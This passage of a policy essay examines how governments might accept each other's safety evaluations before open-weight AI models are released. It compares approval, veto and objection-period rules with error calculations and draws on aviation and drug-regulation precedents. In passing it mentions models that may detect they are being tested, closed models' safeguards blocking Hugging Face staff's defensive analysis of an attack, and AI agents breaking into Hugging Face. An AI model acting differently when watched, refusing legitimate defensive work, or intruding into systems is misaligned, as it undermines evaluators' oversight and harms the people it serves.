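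The guidance also leaves out much of what an open-weight approval would need. It does not cover how to interpret results, so it does not help decide what score should block a release. It excludes attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of whether a model helps people with a harmful task more than an internet search would. It does not specify how much further training to attempt. It is written for outside evaluators working for businesses and governments, not for regulators who have to accept each other's work.

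Even within those limits, the network has not settled whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice, or which steps a poorly funded tester should prioritize. No one yet has a reliable way to tell that a model has detected a test if its output doesn't mention it. UK AISI says the members plan to focus on agents next.

### Access to unreleased models

A partner can check a home regulator's result before release only if it has access to the model, and a developer or its government can block that access. On 11 October 2026 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, and had since reversed that request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account of the story in The Straits Times, gives neither a date nor a reason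 for the original request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so both the request and its reversal rest on the Telegraph's reporting alone.

If the report is right, even a close ally's access depended on the American government's goodwill. In their 2024 memorandum, the American and British institutes promised a shared approach to testing, but the joint test they specified was on a publicly accessible model, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American member of the network, said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. A country that lost access would depend more on American findings and be less able to check them. An agreement could address this by requiring any developer that applies for approval in one member country to let the other members'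 laboratories test the model too.

Testing open weights takes deeper access than testing a hosted service. Testers can test a hosted model by sending it questions, but to try training away an open model's safeguards, they need either the weights or a way to run training on the developer's machines. Sending the weights to several governments would create more places from which they could be stolen. If the home regulator then refused the release, every partner would have weights that one of them had judged too dangerous to publish. Sharing the weights might also count as an export under American law, or need a licence under China's draft rules.

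Partner officials could work inside the home regulator's laboratory so that the file would not have to be moved. The FDA gained confidence in European inspectorates partly by watching the EU's own audits, and AI testers could watch each other in a similar way. The visitors would see how the home team worked, but they might have little time to try their own ideas.

### Article 39 of the EU AI Act

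EU law already contains one route for accepting foreign AI assessments. Under the AI Act, "notified bodies" authorised by EU countries check certain AI systems against EU rules. Article 39 allows a body from outside the EU to do the same work if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body either meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies, such as independence and competence, or ensures an equivalent level of compliance.

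This is closest to the third row of the table, since the EU would confirm that a laboratory is fit to do the work. The laboratory would apply European rules, much as the FAA can check a Boeing door against the European rule on doors. Article 39 does not let the EU adopt a conclusion that a foreign regulator reached under its own country's law. It doesn't require the other country to accept European assessments either, although the agreement could.

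Article 39 of the EU AI Act would also be the wrong tool for an open-weight release. It concerns notified bodies, which assess certain high-risk systems, such as some biometric systems and AI safety components in products like medical devices. The Act covers general-purpose models, including large open-weight language models, in a separate chapter that the Commission enforces. That chapter gives notified bodies no role and does not require approval before a developer publishes weights. The Commission can evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It could presumably consider a British or Japanese test report as evidence, but Article 39 would not require it to accept the result.

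Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, however, evaluations of these models must be reproducible, measure what they are meant to, and give results that carry over to real conditions. A foreign test report that met those standards would be a natural candidate for recognition, but the EU would probably need a new agreement, and perhaps new legislation, before it could promise to accept such reports.

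## Choosing between one approval, a veto and an objection period

Governments that accept each other's test reports can still disagree about whether a developer should publish a model. Since published weights reach every country, the members of a scheme would need one decision that covers them all, and there are three basic ways to reach it. A single-approval rule lets any one member permit release for all members. A veto rule lets any one member block it. With an objection period, the home regulator decides, and the other members have a fixed time to contest its approval before it takes effect.

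### How the rules combine mistakes

A regulator can make a false approval, which permits a release it should have blocked, or a false refusal, which blocks one it should have permitted. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) showed that an organisation's structure affects how its members' errors of both kinds combine. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) used "polyarchy" for an organisation that accepts a project as soon as any one member approves it. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. The single-approval rule turns a group of regulators into a polyarchy, and the veto rule gives the same results as a hierarchy.

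Suppose that ten regulators each wrongly approve 5% of dangerous models and wrongly refuse 10% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent. These rates are assumptions, since no government has tried any of the rules on AI.

Under the single-approval rule, the developer of a dangerous model can apply to all ten members in turn and needs only one to approve it by mistake. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the model is approved about 40% of the time. If one member is lenient and approves 30% of dangerous models, that rises to 1 − 0.95^9 × 0.70, or 56%. A safe model almost never fails, because all ten would have to refuse it. Most of the danger comes from repeated attempts, since a developer that could apply to only one of the stricter members would succeed 5% of the time. The rules on where developers may apply therefore matter as much as the number of approvals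 they need.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the same effect among people who all want the best for everyone. Each person estimates the value of an action with some random error, and anyone who thinks the value is positive can go ahead alone. The person who overestimates the value most therefore decides for the group. In their example, the action's true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, and with four people the chance that someone takes it is about 50%. They note that obeying national laws doesn't always help, because the country that rates an action most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

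Under the veto rule, a dangerous model is released only if all ten regulators err, which happens about once in ten trillion times. But a safe model is released only if all ten decide correctly. The chance of that is 0.9^10, or 35%, so the rule wrongly blocks about 65% of safe models. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, since the most pessimistic regulator now decides.

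A rule that blocks a release only when two members object lies between these extremes. In Sah and Stiglitz's general formula, a model that each of *n* regulators approves with probability *p* gets at least *k* approvals with probability

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* regulators out of *n*. Setting *n* = 10, *k* = 9 and *p* = 0.9 shows that the two-objection rule wrongly blocks about 26% of safe models. It still lets a dangerous one through less than once in ten billion times.

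These figures depend on the size of the group. With twenty members, a veto rule would block 88% of safe models and a two-objection rule would block 61%. Sah and Stiglitz find that the best number of required approvals rises as a committee grows, but by less than the number of new members. A scheme that expects to expand should therefore raise the number of objections needed to block a release as it adds members.

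The calculation also assumes each regulator's error rates are fixed, but sensible regulators would adjust to the rule. Under a single-approval rule, each should demand stronger evidence than if it were deciding alone, since its approval matters only when everyone else has refused. In one example, Bostrom and colleagues find that each of four people should act only if their own estimate of the value exceeds zero by one standard deviation of the error. Under a veto rule, each regulator should be slower to refuse. Officials may not adjust this way, because the public sees harm from a model they approved more easily than the benefit lost from one they refused.

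### When regulators make the same mistake

Regulators' errors would not really be independent, because several regulators might run the same published test or read the same developer's report. EASA and Canada both relied on the FAA's work when they certified the 737 MAX, and so repeated its mistake.

Suppose that all ten regulators rely on one shared test half the time and judge independently the rest of the time, and that the test, like a single regulator, wrongly passes 5% of dangerous models. When the shared test passes a dangerous model, all ten regulators approve it. Even a veto rule would then release about 2.5% of dangerous models, or one in forty, compared with one in ten trillion if the regulators always judged independently.

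The table compares five rules with and without shared errors. For the objection period, it assumes that the developer can apply to only one home regulator, that each of the other nine members objects if it disagrees with an approval, and that a panel as fallible as a single regulator then rules on the objection. In the cases with shared errors, the panel relies on the same test as the regulators.

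| Rule | Dangerous models released, independent errors | Safe models blocked, independent errors | Dangerous models released, test shared half the time | Safe models blocked, test shared half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one approval permits | 40% | under 0.01% | 23% | 5% |
| Any one refusal blocks | under 0.01% | 65% | 2.5% | 38% |
| Two refusals block | under 0.01% | 26% | 2.5% | 18% |
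| Six of ten must approve | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Objection period with a panel | 0.25% | 16% | 2.6% | 13% |

The single-approval rule still releases far more dangerous models than the others, and the veto rule still blocks far more safe ones. But the veto no longer gives the near-perfect protection it seemed to offer, and adding members can't restore it, because extra votes don't correct errors in a test that all members share. If the shared test always missed a dangerous ability, perhaps because it left out the kind of further training that brings the ability out, every rule in the table would release that model whenever the members relied on the test. Agreeing on common tests makes results easier to compare but also spreads any mistake in the tests to every member, so each member should probably keep some tests of its own.

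A majority vote looks best in the table, but it needs ten full reviews of every model, and some members may be unable to do a full review. An objection period needs one full review and nine lighter ones. The table may overstate how well an objection period works, because a member that reads a report without testing the model is less likely to notice a mistake than one that repeats the work.

The table also doesn't show the main argument for a veto. Suppose nine regulators share one test and the tenth uses its own. If the shared test wrongly passes a dangerous model, a veto rule still gives the tenth regulator a chance to stop it. Under that rule, 0.25% of dangerous models are released. Under a two-objection rule, the tenth regulator can't block a model alone, so 5% of dangerous models are released. The veto also blocks more safe models in this case, 19% against 10% for the two-objection rule.

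### Thalidomide and the lone refusal

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company asked the FDA to approve thalidomide, a sedative developed in Germany and often prescribed for morning sickness. It was already on sale in about two dozen countries, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor who had worked there for a month. In her autobiography, quoted in WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), she recalled that her supervisors had expected no trouble with a sleeping pill.

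Kelsey rejected Merrell's application to sell thalidomide. Smithsonian Magazine reports that she found too few clinical reports, and that these rested largely on doctors' testimonials. A Merrell executive pursued her with phone calls, letters and visits. The company regarded American approval as a formality because the drug was already selling elsewhere, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Thalidomide turned out to have caused thousands of birth defects in Germany and Great Britain, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Frances Kathleen Oldham Kelsey, MD*.

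If the United States had been bound by a single-approval rule with the countries already selling thalidomide, the drug would have been in American pharmacies before Kelsey began her review. A two-objection rule might not have stopped it either. The case is weaker evidence against pooling decisions than it seems, because in 1960 many countries let companies sell a new drug without any official safety review, so the sale of thalidomide in a country did not always mean that its regulator had judged the drug safe.

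When Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, nobody had shown that it harmed unborn children. She objected to the poor quality of the evidence. Under the EU's current drug procedure, an objecting country must show a potential serious risk and can't simply ask for another trial, so her objection might have failed.

If the FDA had not objected within 60 days, thalidomide would have gone on sale automatically. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, remembered this happening to at least one drug. Thalidomide was only her second application, so she had no backlog. A busier reviewer might have missed the deadline.

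### What wrong refusals cost

Refusing a safe product also does harm, and economists have tried to measure that harm for drugs. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an essay that argues for faster approvals, cites Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the 1962 law that made American companies prove that their drugs worked. Peltzman found that the law had not measurably improved safety but had greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs, leaving consumers worse off overall. In 1974 Wardell described a "drug lag", in which new drugs systematically became available later in the United States than in other developed countries, including Britain.

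These studies don't show that Kelsey should have approved thalidomide. She refused it under the older requirement to show that a drug was safe, whereas Peltzman was judging the later requirement to show that it worked. Much else changed in medicine during those years, so the law may not account for the whole slowdown. Britain got new drugs sooner, but it also got thalidomide. A release approval for AI would resemble the older requirement, since it would not require a model to be useful.

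Delay can also stop a product from arriving at all. Raposo (2019), in *Safe Drugs Versus Innovative Drugs (Can We Have Both?)*, notes that a company may abandon a drug because the approval process demands too much. *Transition from drug lag to drug loss in pediatric oncology* compares American and Japanese approvals of children's cancer drugs. Among drugs that Japan eventually approved, the median delay after American approval fell from 48.9 months to 21.1 months for those approved after 2017. But the median leaves out the substantial proportion that remained unapproved in Japan two years on. If a scheme for open weights wrongly blocked most safe models, some developers would probably stop applying and offer their models only through their own servers, and the scheme's record of refusals would not include those models.

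Users who can't get one product may choose a worse one. In Lebanon, people interviewed for *Extent and causes of the collapse in the registration of innovative medications* said that approval delays had pushed patients towards unregulated, counterfeit and smuggled medicines. These are opinions, and the interviews don't measure how many patients switched. If a scheme refused an open-weight model that its developer had tested carefully, people could keep using a less careful developer's model that they had already downloaded, with no need for smuggling.

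Some benefits of open models are commercial. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told US lawmakers that these models bring lower AI costs and other gains to every industry sector (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Any company with servers can host a published model, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* argues that competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Canada's government also sees a strategic benefit. Its 2026 national AI strategy presents open models as an alternative to depending on a few proprietary systems, The Legal 500 reports.

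Defenders against hackers may lose the most. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. When its staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers. The Manhattan Institute, which wants more American open releases, cites the episode to support its case. This is only one incident, but it shows how restrictions aimed at attackers can also hamper defenders.

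*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the delay from withholding an AI system, which affects only people who can't get something similar elsewhere, for example by stealing weights or using a foreign release. In the baseline, well-equipped attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after about 1.43 years. If these waiting times are exponentially distributed, 61% of such attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute within a year. Publishing the system immediately would therefore give more new capability to defenders than to those attackers, if it was equally useful to both.

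Including low-skilled criminals changes the answer, because they may have no substitute and would gain nearly everything from a release. The acquisition times are also assumed, not measured. Commey found that each of four policies, from keeping the model on the developer's servers to publishing it with minimal restrictions, came out best under some set of assumptions. The model is most useful for identifying what a regulator considering a refusal should estimate, namely how long each group would be delayed and how many people could do something they could not do before.

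Two recent comparisons suggest that refusing a release may cause only a short delay. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Other leading open-weight models did about as well. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that the best open Chinese models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months on hacking tasks, according to the Manhattan Institute. Refusing the first model to cross a dangerous threshold could still cause a delay of several months.

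### How much worse a wrong release has to be

Sah and Stiglitz combine error rates with the consequences of errors. In the simplest case, where half of all applications concern dangerous models, the best rule for given error rates depends on the ratio of the harm a dangerous release does to the good a safe one does. Suppose nine regulators approve a model and one refuses. If their errors are independent and occur at the assumed rates, this result is about 21 billion times likelier for a safe model than for a dangerous one. Letting the single refusal block the release therefore makes sense only if the ratio is at least about 21 billion. Requiring six approvals out of ten is best when the ratio is between about 24 and 4,200.

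If nine of the ten regulators share a test, their nine approvals count as one piece of evidence. Nine approvals and one objection are then only about 1.9 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one, and a veto by the regulator with its own test is worthwhile once a dangerous release does about twice as much harm as a safe one does good. Members should therefore find out whether a lone objector tested the model differently, since a vote count doesn't show this.

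A permanent release raises the harm side of the ratio, because every future misuse of the copies counts. A refusal is easier to reverse but can also do lasting harm. If hackers break into a hospital during a two-month delay, ending the delay won't recover the hospital's data.

### Vetoes for commercial or political ends

The calculations so far assume that every member is trying to judge safety. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who can each veto its resolutions, have often had other aims. Bostrom and colleagues mention the Soviet Union blocking applications for UN membership, the United States blocking resolutions that criticised Israel, and Russia and China blocking resolutions on Syria. Governments usually defend such votes as good for everyone. In 2011 the United States said that a resolution condemning Israeli settlements would impede peace talks. An outsider can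 rarely prove that a government doesn't believe its own argument, even a technical one, as the Gulfstream dispute showed.

Members of an AI scheme would have commercial reasons to refuse a release. A country whose companies sell access to closed models might veto a free competitor, and even a few months' delay would be worth money to those companies. A government might also object to a model because it dislikes how the model answers questions about the country's history or leaders.

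If one of ten members always refuses, a veto rule blocks every model. A two-objection rule then lets any one of the other nine block a model, and wrongly blocks 61% of safe models. A rule requiring six of ten approvals blocks less than 1%. The two-objection rule prevents one hostile member from blocking every model, but two allied governments could still do so.

The EU faced a similar problem with genetically modified crops. Some member states used safeguard clauses and emergency measures to restrict the growing of crops that the EU had already authorised, according to the preamble to a later EU law, available on EUR-Lex. In 2015 the EU responded by letting each country ban cultivation on its own territory, without changing the common scientific evaluation. A government could then act on domestic opposition without claiming that the crop was dangerous. The same compromise isn't possible for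 published weights, because a government that wants to keep a model out of its territory can only try to stop the release for everyone.

### Designing an objection period

An objection period suits open weights better than a single approval or a veto, because it lets other members catch a mistake without letting any of them block a release indefinitely. EU data protection law uses one. When a case affects several countries, one national regulator leads it and sends a draft decision to the others, which have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". *Guidelines 9/2020 on relevant and reasoned objection under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) explains the procedure. The European Data Protection Board, the regulators' joint body, adopted the guidelines in March 2021 after a consultation, according to SCC Online. These cases concern breaches of privacy law rather than product approvals,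 so they offer a model of procedure but no evidence about safety.

The objection period should give members enough time to rerun part of the tests and try some further training of their own, but a slow procedure could outlast the model's lead over its competitors. The voluntary American review lasts up to 30 days. Under *Placing on the Market of GMOs as or in Products*, part of *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), EU countries have 60 days to object to a genetically modified product and 105 days to reach agreement. If an objection stands, the directive allows another 120 days for a decision. The total of 225 days is longer than the four to seven months by which open Chinese models trail the frontier in hacking. A drafter might choose 30 days, extendable once to 60, and start counting only when the home regulator has handed over its logs and given the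 other members access to the model.

Defenders could use that time too, if the home regulator gave selected security teams the model when the period began. Commey points out that a head start works only if defenders deploy their protection before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. Suppose deployment takes three months on average, with times varying as in Commey's model, and attackers find substitutes at the model's baseline rate. A given defender would then have a 27% chance of deploying in time with a 30-day period, 45% with 60 days and 57% with 90. The calculation ignores the risk of a leak, which rises with each extra recipient.

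Under the EDPB guidelines, an objection is relevant only if accepting it would change the conclusion, so general comments and disagreements over wording don't count. The objector must also show that the draft decision poses a significant risk. An AI agreement could admit objections that the published file is not the one the laboratory tested, that the testers made too little effort to bring out the model's abilities, or that new evidence points to serious harm. It could exclude objections about competition, the developer's nationality or the political content of the model's answers.

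The agreement has to accept the objection that the evidence is insufficient, or a reviewer like Kelsey would have no grounds to object. But a government can always demand one more test, so the agreement could require the objecting government to name the missing test and say in advance what result it would accept. The EDPB similarly advises objectors to propose new wording that would solve the problem.

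The EDPB expects an objector to send its facts, documents and legal arguments in one submission, and counts only what arrives before the deadline. It asks for less detail if the lead regulator shared too little for the others to understand the case. This exception is worth copying, because a home regulator that sends only a score can't reasonably expect a detailed objection. A member that relies on secret intelligence about likely attackers could show it to a few cleared officials from other countries. If it won't show anyone, the drafter has to choose between a rule that could ignore a real danger and one that admits an objection nobody else can check.

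The lead data protection regulator can accept the objection and revise its draft, and the others then have two weeks to object again. Otherwise the case goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which first decides whether the objection is relevant and reasoned. The board has one month, or two for complex cases, to adopt a decision by a two-thirds majority. If it fails, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority, with the chair's vote settling a tie, according to the EDPB's answers to common questions. Even a complex case should therefore end about three and a half months after the draft went out, not counting any time the lead regulator takes to refer it.

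A technical panel could settle factual disputes about an AI model before any vote. Sah and Stiglitz assume that members pass on only a yes or a no, without their reasons, but a panel can look at the logs and ask why two laboratories disagree. The members would still have to vote on whether the risk was acceptable. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote as one possible remedy because it follows the middle opinion and so resists outliers, though they accept that another voting procedure might be better. They also see an argument for excluding a country that means to go ahead whatever the result. Excluding countries whose companies compete with the applicant would be harder, since those countries probably have most of the people able to judge the evidence.

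Under *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a regulator that doesn't object within a reasonable period set by the chair counts as agreeing in some of the European Data Protection Board's procedures. The FDA worked under a similar default in 1960. If silence counted as refusal, a member could block a release by doing nothing, but counting it as consent is risky when some members have too few staff to review the release. An agreement could count silence as consent only after at least two members besides the home regulator had confirmed that they had rerun part of the tests.

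When EU governments split over a genetically modified product, the committee that represents them may give "no opinion", and the Commission must still make a decision within a reasonable time, according to EU Monitor. Separate countries have no Commission to decide for them. Since nobody can recall published weights, a deadlock should probably block the release at first, perhaps for 60 days, and extending the block should require a majority. A single objector could then delay a model long enough for others to check its claim, but could not block it permanently.

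A 60-day block would have been too short for thalidomide. The first published reports of nerve damage appeared in December 1960, about three months after Merrell applied, and the German manufacturer did not withdraw the drug until November 1961, after doctors had linked it to birth defects. That evidence came from patients in countries that had allowed the drug. Members of an AI scheme could not wait for such evidence, because once any country had allowed the weights to be released, they would be available everywhere. The objecting member would have to find its evidence by testing, so the length of the block should depend on how quickly members' laboratories can test a model.

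## Rating foreign AI regulators and downgrading them

An objection period gives the other members a month or two to check an approval, and they would use that time better if they already knew which home regulators to doubt. Aviation and health bodies publish grades, called trust categories, that determine how much of a foreign regulator's work others accept. The grade applies to the government, so a careful airline can be barred from adding routes because its national authority has too few inspectors. No government or international body appears to publish such a grade for AI regulators.

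### How four grading systems work

The FAA began rating foreign aviation authorities in the 1990s. According to the FAA, when a foreign airline applies for a permit to fly to the United States, the Department of Transportation asks the FAA whether the airline's own government can certify and supervise it. FAA officials normally visit that government's aviation authority and work through a checklist of eight elements, including its laws, operating rules and organisation. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013) also lets them use information from other reliable sources instead of visiting. The FAA rates the authority Category 1 if it meets ICAO's standards for supervising airlines and Category 2 if it doesn't.

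ICAO audits its member countries on the same eight elements and publishes a percentage score for each, showing how much of the required oversight is in place. It issues a separate warning, called a "significant safety concern," when a country lets an approval holder, such as an airline, keep using its approval without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international flights. ICAO can't ground airlines, so other governments decide how to respond.

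The European Commission can ban airlines from EU airspace, wholly or partly, on the advice of a committee of national experts (European Commission, *EU Air Safety List*). After the June 2026 update, the Air Safety List contained 154 banned airlines. FlyMag reports that 126 were listed because regulators in 16 countries had supervised them inadequately. Another 22 were certified in Russia, and only six were listed for their own failings. The Commission can also list airlines that don't fly to Europe, to warn travellers (Delpero 2026, *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why*).

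The World Health Organization (WHO) rates drug regulators on four maturity levels, separately for medicines and vaccines, using about 300 indicators in nine areas such as laboratory testing and clinical trials. Level 3 is the minimum for supervising a country's own market, according to the Gates Foundation, which supported the work. A regulator that has reached level 3 can become a WHO Listed Authority after a performance evaluation, as described in Devex's *WHO's new listed authority scheme and its benefits*. Each listing covers a stated range of work.

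WHO's listings replaced an older label, "stringent regulatory authority", which mostly went to members of ICH and countries linked to them. Although Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom held the old label, WHO still evaluated them before listing them in August 2025 (PAHO, *WHO designates new WHO-Listed Authorities, strengthening global access to quality-assured medical products*, 2025). An AI scheme could likewise test its founding members instead of assuming they are competent.

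| System | Who assesses, and on what evidence | What a poor grade changes | How a country recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA Category 1 or 2 | The FAA, usually after a visit | Airlines keep existing US flights but can't add any or carry American airlines' flight codes | The FAA finds that the authority meets ICAO standards again |
| ICAO scores and safety concerns | ICAO auditors, from documents and visits | Nothing directly, though other governments may act | ICAO confirms the corrections |
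| EU Air Safety List | The Commission, using information from member states and EASA | Airlines lose some or all access to EU airspace | The Commission accepts evidence of better oversight |
| WHO maturity levels and listings | WHO assessors, using the indicators and a performance evaluation | Other regulators have less reason to rely on its decisions | The regulator improves and WHO assesses it again |

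### Downgraded countries

The FAA downgraded India from Category 1 in January 2014 after finding that it had too few full-time inspectors. Air India and Jet Airways kept their existing flights to the United States but could not add more. The Indian government recruited inspectors, and the FAA restored the rating in April 2015.

Thailand took nearly ten years to regain the same rating. In June 2015 ICAO announced a significant safety concern about how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights that spring. In December the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2, while the European Commission decided not to ban Thai airlines. Thailand then recertified its airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025. No Thai airline was flying to the United States at the time of the downgrade,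 so the rating blocked only new flights and Thailand had less reason to hurry.

The FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021 and restored it in September 2023, after Mexico changed its aviation law and received technical help from the FAA. In the meantime, Aeromexico could not open new American routes, and Delta Air Lines had to stop selling seats on Aeromexico flights under its own code. American airlines could still add flights to Mexico.

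In October 2018 the FAA reassessed Costa Rica, which had held a Category 1 rating since 1996, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Officials discussed the results with the Costa Rican authority the following February, and the downgrade came later. Until then, travellers and other regulators saw a published rating that indicated no problem.

The longest of these cases ended in June 2026, when the Commission removed every Kyrgyz airline from its list after almost 20 years. Its experts had concluded in 2006 that the Kyrgyz authority could not adequately apply and enforce international standards (Gate Checked, 2026). To get the ban lifted, the authority suspended the operating certificates of five local airlines, leaving seven (ch-aviation, *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria*, 2026).

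### Safety and politics

It is uncertain whether these grades reduce accidents. Fatal crashes are so rare that a few years of one country's record are weak evidence, and a better inspectorate may coincide with better airports or newer aircraft. The visible results are mostly changes the assessors asked for, such as more inspectors, new laws and suspended certificates. A survey reported by Travel Tomorrow (2026) found that 70% of Europeans considered the EU list effective at protecting passengers, but public confidence could be high even if the list had never prevented a crash.

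The same survey found that 75% trusted the EU to base the list on safety, without regard to politics or economics. Governments whose regulators were downgraded have been less trusting. India's downgrade came seven weeks after American police arrested an Indian diplomat in New York, but the FAA had audited the Indian authority the previous September, before the arrest. When the FAA downgraded Mexico, President Andrés Manuel López Obrador said that his country met the requirements and that American airlines would benefit. The airlines did benefit, but that doesn't show that the FAA invented the faults, and Mexico later changed its law to correct some of them.

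In April 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Commission added 21 Russian-certified airlines to its list, Travel Tomorrow reported. The Commission insisted that this was a safety decision and not another sanction. Russia had let airlines keep flying foreign-owned aircraft without valid certificates, which breaches ICAO's rules. The listing made little difference to flights to Europe, since the EU had already closed its airspace to Russian airlines. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much the war affected the decision.

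WHO has no drug industry to protect, so it avoids the kind of suspicion that Canada faced over the Gulfstream jets. It may therefore be a better example for an AI scheme to follow than the FAA. But WHO lets others use its grades of regulators as they like. If a grade decided whether an approval took effect in ten countries, whoever awarded it would face far more pressure.

### What a grade for an AI regulator would measure

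The closest attempt so far to rate foreign AI regulators is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, with lead researchers in Beijing and Cambridge. It uses public documents to grade 24 countries on 22 indicators, from S (the highest) to D. It does not combine the grades into a ranking, and cautions that a missing document doesn't prove a missing arrangement. Fewer than 30% of the countries reached S or A on "mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution, and cross-border enforcement capacity".

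The indicator is less useful to a drafter than it sounds, because its grades reflect which governments pursue foreign AI companies more than which would accept a foreign safety finding. A country can earn an A through joint investigations with foreign authorities and rulings against foreign AI companies, together with a complaints channel or market-access review, without accepting anyone else's certificates. A country that had joined an international arrangement for recognising accreditation, but had done none of those other things, would get a D. A trust category would have to measure regulators more directly, on at least five points.

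A regulator should have the legal power to stop a release before publication, and to keep it stopped when a deadline passes. Only five of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference report reached S or A on control over deployment, and the report's rules treat a duty to file paperwork the same as a duty to obtain approval. Neither the American testing centre nor Britain's AI Security Institute has regulatory powers, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The American centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Fable or Mythos days before the Commerce Department restricted them in June, but its evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision. A grade should therefore cover both the testing laboratory and the body that makes the decision.

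Published comparisons of the American and British budgets differ because one includes a loan. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives the American centre $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer gives it about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, which makes the British budget almost six times as large. Britain's AI Security Institute puts its own funding at £66 million a year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate implied by The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, which is roughly consistent with both ratios.

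The gap could change soon. In June the American centre's parent agency planned to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). In October the British government announced another £120 million for its institute, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But budgets are a crude measure, because a regulator that receives two applications a year may need fewer people than one that receives twenty. A better measure would be the hours of expert work and the computing power a regulator can spend on each model.

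**Access to unreleased models.** In April, Britain's institute was the only non-American government body allowed to test Anthropic's Mythos, according to The New York Times. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that in September the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, later confirmed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology can't count on any arrangement being permanent. To earn a high grade, a regulator should have a legal right to test the models it judges, including their weights if the developer plans to publish them.

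**Independence.** Assessors would look for fees, shareholdings and job offers that tie testers to developers. Testers also need some independence from their own government. The Associated Press reports that the American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think a closer connection could bring the centre more influence and money. A partner would care more about whether anyone could change a test result than about whom the centre reports to, and it can't check this if the results are unpublished.

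China has a different weakness. In a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin write that its government has broad authority over technology companies but divides oversight among several agencies. Many of the best technical experts work in research institutes that can't require companies to give them access. An assessor who averaged power and skill across the country could give China a good grade, even though there may be no single Chinese body that has both.

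**A record on blind retests.** The first four points describe what a regulator could do. A strong score on them would not have prevented the 737 MAX failure, since the FAA had the legal powers and specialists but did not know about the expanded software. The most informative test of a regulator is to have other laboratories repeat its work without seeing its results. This is easy for published models but harder for refused ones, whose weights remain secret, so retests would catch false approvals more often than false refusals. A grade based only on published models would therefore favour regulators that refuse too much.

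### A downgrade comes too late for published weights

A downgrade can stop an airline's next route or a factory's next shipment. If partners downgrade an AI regulator for approving a dangerous open-weight model, the downgrade can affect its later decisions but not the copies already made.

Even a well-run reassessment takes time. Four months passed between the FAA's assessment of Costa Rica and the discussion of the results. If an AI regulator wrongly approved 30% of dangerous models and received one such application a month, the chance that it would approve at least one in four months would be 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. These rates are assumptions, but they illustrate why partners shouldn't wait for a bad release before they investigate. They would have to test each regulator before its first approval could bind them.

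Partners would also have to keep the grade current. A draft WHO policy made listings normally valid for at least five years, according to RAPS's *WHO drafts policy on designating regulators*. In April 2026, the American centre hired a director and lost him within days. It stopped publishing its assessments in June, and the next director left after a few months. A five-year grade awarded in March would have been out of date by the summer. An AI grade should probably last a year at most, with an immediate review if the regulator loses its director, its legal powers or its access to models.

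A downgrade can help only with past approvals that have not yet taken effect. If a home regulator fails a check during an objection period, the agreement could freeze all of its approvals still in that period until another member has repeated the tests.

### Probation

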